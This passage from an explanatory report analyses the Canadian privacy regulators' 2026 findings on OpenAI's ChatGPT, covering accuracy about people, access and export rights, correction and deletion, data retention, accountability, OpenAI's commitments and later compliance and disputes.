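More recently, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. Although 4.2% is higher than any of GPT-5-Thinking's rates, the 12.2% starting point suggests that the test was harder rather than that the model was worse. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because its tests and grading methods change.

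The OPC also considered web search, which OpenAI introduced in October 2024. ChatGPT searches when the model determines that a response requires newer or additional information, or when the user asks it to. It links to the pages it used, so users can check a claim about a person against its source. The OPC acknowledged that search does not fully solve the accuracy problem, because ChatGPT does not search every time. The OPC still considered the accuracy complaint conditionally resolved, based on the search feature, the GPT-5 results and better public information.

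OpenAI's current notice, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, acknowledges that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and advises users to verify important information. It says search tools are on by default. It gives no figure for how accurate ChatGPT is about people, although the offices had suggested showing one in ChatGPT itself. To judge that accuracy, someone using ChatGPT to assess a job applicant would have to find a system card and work out what its tests measure.

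### Account data and the export tool

All four laws give people a right of access. On request, an organisation must show them the personal information it holds about them and explain how it has used it and who has received it. People can also have errors corrected. Canadian privacy laws contain no explicit general right to deletion. The duty to delete arises indirectly, when someone withdraws consent or an organisation no longer has a valid reason to keep the information. Quebec law also lets people request the deletion of outdated information.

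OpenAI told the offices that the vast majority of access requests concern account data, such as a user's details and chat history. Users can download this data with the "Export Data" tool, which emails them a link that expires after 24 hours. Investigators who tried the tool received files with names like "model_comparisons.json", in a format that most people would struggle to open or read. The investigators could not understand parts of the export, so they could not tell whether it was complete. The export did not identify third parties that might have received the information or show whether OpenAI had withheld anything.

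Users had difficulty getting more than this. OpenAI answered emailed access requests with directions to the export tool, and users reached the support team only if they wrote again to complain. The email that came with the export did not explain how to challenge it. All four offices found that OpenAI had breached the right of access. OpenAI has since rewritten its automatic reply to explain the options and has promised a more readable export.

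### Asking what the training data contains

Training data is a much harder case. Suppose that Marie, whose brother posted about her multiple sclerosis on an open forum, has a common surname, Tremblay. She asks OpenAI what its training data contains about her.

OpenAI must avoid sending Marie Tremblay information about someone else with the same name. It told the regulators that it releases only information it can link directly and uniquely to the requester, particularly by email address or telephone number. Her brother's post contains neither, so OpenAI will tell her only whether the name "Marie Tremblay" appears in its datasets, which is almost no help to her.

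If the post did contain her email address, OpenAI would still have to find it. The training text has no index of people, so engineers would have to build a custom search, run it over an enormous amount of text, and check that the words around the address did not concern someone else. OpenAI presents the missing index as a privacy safeguard because it makes it harder to compile a profile of Marie, but it also makes it harder for Marie to learn what information OpenAI has about her.

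The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its three partners acknowledged these difficulties. They still found a breach because OpenAI had collected vast amounts of personal information without robust safeguards and was not doing enough to give people access to it.

The OPC was more lenient about future models. It expected the filtering tool to reduce the personal information used in training, and OpenAI said people rarely ask for access to training data. The OPC added that information OpenAI cannot link to one individual may not be personal information, so the risk of harm was limited.

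This reasoning is weak in Marie's case. Anyone who knows her could identify her from the post, whether or not OpenAI can match it to her request. OpenAI provided no recent statistics on requests, and people are unlikely to ask about data they do not know a company has. OpenAI still keeps the unfiltered pages.

On its expanded help page, OpenAI now invites people to support their requests with web addresses and examples of ChatGPT's answers. That would help Marie if she had already found the post, but she is making a request because she does not know what is there.

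### Correcting or deleting a false claim

Suppose one of Marie's clients reads in a ChatGPT answer that Marie has a fraud conviction, which is false. Marie can send OpenAI the conversation and evidence of the error. If OpenAI can verify that the claim is about her, it checks whether the model produces the claim and considers factors such as whether she is a public figure. It may try to correct the model by fine-tuning it. If that is not possible, it adds her name or other verified details to a blocklist. Filters then stop ChatGPT from responding to prompts that contain those details and from displaying them in its answers.

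Blocking a common name such as "Marie Tremblay" would affect everyone who shares it, and would also suppress accurate information about the person asking. OpenAI said it considers shared names case by case. If it cannot verify that the information is about the person asking, it neither corrects nor blocks it. OpenAI gave the offices no figures on how often this happens.

Marie might prefer OpenAI to delete the claim from the model, but a language model has no separate entry that someone could find and erase, as a database does. Each adjustment of its billions of weights builds on the earlier ones, so the effect of any one text mixes with the effects of all the others. OpenAI has no record of which text changed which weight. The claim about Marie may not have come from any one text, since a model can generate a made-up conviction from patterns in text about other people.

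OpenAI handles deletion requests by blocking the person's verified details in outputs and removing them from future training runs, but existing models keep whatever they learned. OpenAI says on a help page that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data. This is true in the sense that nobody can open a model and find the original page, but a model can sometimes reproduce text it was trained on. OpenAI told the regulators that it trains its models to reduce the risk of this.

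OpenAI may refuse to delete information about public figures. It generally treats people as public figures if they have a Wikipedia page. The offices did not have enough evidence to judge how well this process works. OpenAI has since developed a way to block a single detail about a public figure while leaving the rest available, which the OPC considered an improvement.

The OPC accepted output blocking as possibly the only realistic alternative, because nobody can guarantee that a corrected model will never repeat an error. It also relied on the fact that, after a correction request, OpenAI can now prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about that person, so that it draws on current pages as well as its training. The OPC concluded that these measures, together with the filtering tool, give people an adequate way to correct and delete information. It expects OpenAI to keep looking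 for better methods where full correction or deletion is not feasible.

Web search should work well for a politician with extensive and reliable press coverage, but for Marie it might find nothing useful, or it might find her brother's post. The investigators had seen a similar problem in their tests, where GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 in reply to the same questions. The models differed in other ways too, but searching could plausibly make an answer about a private person both more accurate and more intrusive.

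The CAI also considered the complaint about individual rights conditionally resolved. It accepted that OpenAI's technical difficulties might sometimes amount to a "serious practical difficulty" under Quebec's access rules. But Quebec has a separate procedure for disputes over access, correction and the spread of personal information, and the CAI said such disputes depend on the facts of each case. Its acceptance of OpenAI's general measures therefore does not determine the outcome if someone challenges a refusal.

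## What the regulators decided and what OpenAI agreed to do

The offices' last two questions were how long OpenAI keeps personal information and whether it had taken responsibility for that information when it released ChatGPT. All four offices found that OpenAI had broken the law on both.

### How long OpenAI keeps what it collects

If a man deleted his old forum post about his sister's illness, OpenAI's copy would remain. All four privacy laws require a company to destroy personal information it no longer needs, or at least to remove what identifies people. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners found that, while they were gathering evidence, OpenAI had policies for trade secrets and customer data but was still writing its formal policy for personal information.

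OpenAI had already set time limits for some of its users' data. When someone deleted an account or turned off their chat history, OpenAI deleted the account data or conversations within 30 days, with exceptions for purposes such as fraud prevention. It kept the conversations it trained on for up to three years. But it had no schedule for deleting raw web pages, which it kept "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models". Since OpenAI keeps training new models, it could keep those pages indefinitely.

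OpenAI defended keeping the original data as ordinary scientific practice. It can use the data to repeat a training run under different settings, examine how the data affected the results, and try better filters on the same pages. These are good reasons to keep some data for some time, but the offices were more worried about a breach. The raw pages may include pirated material, adult sites and sites that compile personal details, which OpenAI removes only when it later prepares the training data. They probably also include pages that people have since corrected or taken down.

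After the Preliminary Report, OpenAI adopted a formal retention policy and a schedule for its users' data. It now uses criteria instead of dates to decide how long to keep web data. Once it no longer needs a dataset for training or for repeating its research, it retires the dataset and keeps it only as a historical record, for instance to show that past research was valid. A small group of employees can open the archive. The OPC thought this could be reasonable if OpenAI retires datasets promptly, never uses them to develop models again, still honours people's rights over them and regularly reviews whether to keep them.

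But the OPC accepted this only for "future datasets collected lawfully". That excludes the pages OpenAI had already gathered for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the OPC found it had collected without valid consent. The biggest gap in the agreement seems to be that none of the published commitments requires OpenAI to destroy those pages or stop training on them.

The CAI was stricter. Quebec's Act requires a company to destroy or anonymise personal information once the information has served the purposes for which it was collected. OpenAI argued that keeping training data served a purpose it had disclosed to users, and that it tells users the retention period if they ask. The CAI replied that when OpenAI collects users' information, it should tell them specifically that it will keep the information to develop later models and as a historical record. Otherwise, it should destroy or anonymise the information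 when it has finished using it. This remedy would help ChatGPT users more than someone like Marie, who may never see a notice from OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI was accountable

The four laws require a company to put someone in charge of privacy compliance and adopt policies to put it into practice. OpenAI pointed to its external privacy officer, its complaints procedures, its security measures and its network of outside experts who test its models for faults. It also had a governance, risk and compliance team that helped train its staff. The offices credited these efforts, but OpenAI had created the team during the investigation and announced the network ten months after ChatGPT's launch.

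More importantly, OpenAI had released ChatGPT without measuring how accurate its output about people was and without a retention policy for the personal information collected to build it.

The offices also quoted one of OpenAI's co-founders, who told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that the company's biggest worry before the launch was that the model "likes to fabricate things". Limited tests suggested that the model was somewhat more factual and safer than other models, so OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI did not dispute the quotation but objected to the offices relying on it for this finding.

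The objection has some force, because the offices had said they used press reports only for context and illustration, but here they wrote that the interview helped demonstrate that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without the processes it needed to comply with privacy law. The finding still stands without the interview, because OpenAI had confirmed both omissions. The interview mainly shows that OpenAI was comparing ChatGPT with its competitors, while the legal question was whether ChatGPT's information about people was accurate enough for the ways people would use it.

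### The four decisions and the powers behind them

| Office | Decision |
|---|---|
| OPC (federal) | Well-founded and conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Well-founded and unresolved |
| Alberta | Well-founded and unresolved |
| CAI (Quebec) | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness or accuracy |

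The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* lists consent as the only unresolved issue in Quebec, but the full findings also list retention.

The British Columbia and Alberta regulators based their overall result on the lack of consent for scraped data. They welcomed OpenAI's new measures and agreed to help monitor its promises, but the matter will remain unresolved under their Acts even if OpenAI keeps every promise.

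None of the offices ordered OpenAI to do anything in the May 2026 findings. The OPC had no power to issue orders under PIPEDA, but after it reports, a dispute can go to the Federal Court, which can order a company to change its practices and award damages. The provincial offices can issue orders. British Columbia and Alberta can order a company to stop collecting personal information unlawfully and to destroy what it has, and both had issued orders against Clearview. The CAI can also impose administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

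Two offices with these powers found that OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent but ordered nothing. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already retired both models and the offices had declined to decide whether later ones comply. That reason does not apply to the old datasets, which OpenAI still has and which an order could have covered.

In footnotes to its recommendations on consent and retention, the CAI reserved the right to investigate further and to issue orders about how OpenAI carries out those recommendations.

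### What the offices asked for and what they got

In the Preliminary Report, the offices made ten joint recommendations, five to be completed within three months of the final report and five within six. OpenAI disputed the findings but still negotiated, and some of its promises differ a good deal from what the offices asked for. Its three-month deadline fell on 6 August 2026 and its six-month deadline on 6 November.

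| Subject | What the offices recommended | What OpenAI did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Stop collecting from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums | Mask personal details before training |
| Sensitive details in chats | A permanent, conspicuous notice in ChatGPT | A notice before the first prompt for people without an account, by 6 August, and a blog post for Canadians |
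| Consent | Generally, express consent for sensitive information or unexpected uses | Better filtering and more public explanation, but no express consent for web data |
| Existing models | Untrain them, or show why this is impossible | Retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and said untraining is not feasible |
| Accuracy | Measure accuracy about people, tell users the result, and give a source for each personal fact or mark it as unsourced | Published test results, web search, and a link in the blog post to a help page on accuracy |
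| Data exports | Make them readable and explain how to challenge them | Agreed to both, by 6 November |
| Raw datasets | Set retention periods | Criteria for retiring datasets, and a report to the offices on controls over retired ones, by 6 November |

OpenAI's commitments on exports came closest to what the regulators recommended, because the problem there was easy to see and easy to fix. For web data, OpenAI chose to filter forum posts instead of avoiding them, which leaves the personal information in its raw files.

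The offices did not require OpenAI to try to untrain its models. They record in a footnote that OpenAI told them it had not used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as base models for training its current ones. A new model built on GPT-4 could have inherited what GPT-4 learned from unfiltered text. Retiring GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was probably not much of a sacrifice for OpenAI, which regularly replaces old models with better ones.

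OpenAI made one promise that went beyond the ten recommendations. It agreed to test, by 6 November, a protection for public figures' children and other relatives who are minors and not public figures themselves. ChatGPT would refuse to give such a child's name or date of birth, even if a current web page contained it. OpenAI did not commit to introducing the protection after the test.

OpenAI also agreed to send the offices quarterly reports, with corroborating evidence, until it has met all the commitments. This could be the most useful promise, because so much of the investigation depended on OpenAI's unsupported statements. The offices did not say they would publish the reports.

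Quebec's regulator made four further recommendations, and OpenAI's published commitments match only one of them, the notice for people using ChatGPT without an account. The other three are harder for OpenAI:

- check that people whose information it scrapes knew, when they first gave it, that others could reuse it to train AI
- turn off training on users' chats by default
- tell users about keeping data as a historical record, or else destroy or anonymise the data

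### Why the OPC accepted less

The OPC asked whether each commitment served the intention behind a recommendation, rather than whether OpenAI had followed the recommendation exactly. It described this as a "pragmatic and flexible" reading of PIPEDA, which requires the OPC to balance privacy against businesses' need to use personal information for appropriate purposes. Dufresne (2026) said in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* that the measures would significantly limit the personal information used to train new models and make Canadians more aware of what using ChatGPT involves. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators said they had also been pragmatic, but that their more specific Acts gave them less flexibility.

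Judging a company by whether it achieves the intended result makes sense when it finds a better method. If filtering protects people as well as avoiding forums would, there is little reason to insist on the cruder method of avoiding forums. That standard of judgment is less convincing on accuracy, because OpenAI publishes its test results in system cards that few users will open.

The OPC also had a practical reason to negotiate, which it did not cite. It could compel OpenAI only by going to court, which is slow, as its long dispute with Facebook shows. By negotiating, it got promises with deadlines, which the provincial offices could help monitor.

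The regulators' public summaries suggest that they were not equally confident about OpenAI's changes. In the federal summary, the OPC states as fact that OpenAI has retired the older models and built the current ones with the new safeguards. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta published a nearly identical summary with *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), but wrote that OpenAI "has indicated" these things. Alberta's wording is more accurate because the offices did not test the later models.

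### Reactions to the findings

Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, was the most openly critical. In her office's announcement, she said it was "unfortunate and disappointing" that technology companies had moved so fast without first making sure they complied with privacy law. She noted that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT nearly two decades after Canadian privacy law began to apply to the private sector. She said lawmakers now had to modernise the law so that AI companies could keep innovating without sacrificing privacy.

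Dufresne was more positive, saying in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026) that the regulators had identified emerging privacy issues "early". That description is generous, because the regulators reported their findings almost three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, although OpenAI changed some of its practices during the investigation.

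OpenAI was much friendlier in public than in its formal reply. Its spokesperson Shane Bauer referred to "a collaborative process with the commissioners" and said the company cared deeply about users' privacy, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. He mentioned only users, although some of the most serious findings concerned people who may never have used ChatGPT.

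### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI said on 6 May that it had published the promised blog post for Canadians. Several web searches in early December 2026 did not turn up the post. OpenAI may still have published it, but it can only inform Canadians who find it.

The clearest public evidence of compliance is the expanded help page on how OpenAI develops its models, which OpenAI had published by mid-July, ahead of the August deadline. The page still does not mention social media by name, but OpenAI improved it by removing the April 2025 version's claim that it did not intentionally collect personal information for training.

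OpenAI has also added a passage to the page stating that it keeps training data only as long as reasonably necessary, including for "related scientific research purposes". It gives no fixed period. This partly meets the request of Quebec's regulator, the CAI, which wanted users to be told this when OpenAI collects their information, but few users will read a help page at that moment. OpenAI still cites "legitimate interests", a legal ground in Europe but not in Canada, to justify using personal information in training, and does not mention the implied consent it relies on in Canada.

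Less public evidence is available about the other promises. On 18 May, OpenAI changed its privacy policy to give people without an account a second way to opt out of training, through ChatGPT's settings, according to ConductAtlas's change log (2026). This is useful, but it is not the notice that OpenAI promised to show them before their first prompt. Public sources also leave it unclear whether OpenAI has improved its exports, reported on its retired datasets or tested the protection for children. As of early December, a month after the last deadline, the OPC does not appear to have commented publicly on OpenAI's compliance.

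OpenAI also seems not to have changed the default that Quebec's regulator objected to. In March 2026, before the findings, OpenAI stated in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT trains on users' conversations unless they opt out. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a website critical of AI, described the same default on 11 September. It also relayed complaints from users who had found training switched back on after app updates or plan changes, though OpenAI maintained that it respects opt-outs. These complaints are anecdotal. The post is also about consumer ChatGPT in general, so OpenAI could have changed the default in Quebec alone.

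### A new dispute in British Columbia and calls for reform

In a separate case, OpenAI is now challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy regulator. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the shooter had got around the ban with a second account. The regulator opened an investigation and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October that OpenAI had asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order.

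The case shows that OpenAI is willing to contest a binding order in court, though it does not concern how OpenAI trains its models. Dufresne had said at the May news conference that the question of when companies should alert the authorities was a separate issue, which Parliament might take up.

Parliament may also change the privacy rules. *Faster AI, tighter data, and the CIO in the middle* (Kervin, 2026) describes a federal bill, C-36, that would tighten the rules on companies' data while the government urges businesses to adopt AI quickly.

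British Columbia's commissioner also wants reform, even though his office applied the existing consent rules strictly to OpenAI. In *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, on 29 October, Harvey (2026) said consent was worth upholding but had been "warped beyond recognition". He compared giving consent today to sitting in a jetliner's cockpit with a thick manual and a control stick that may not be connected to anything.
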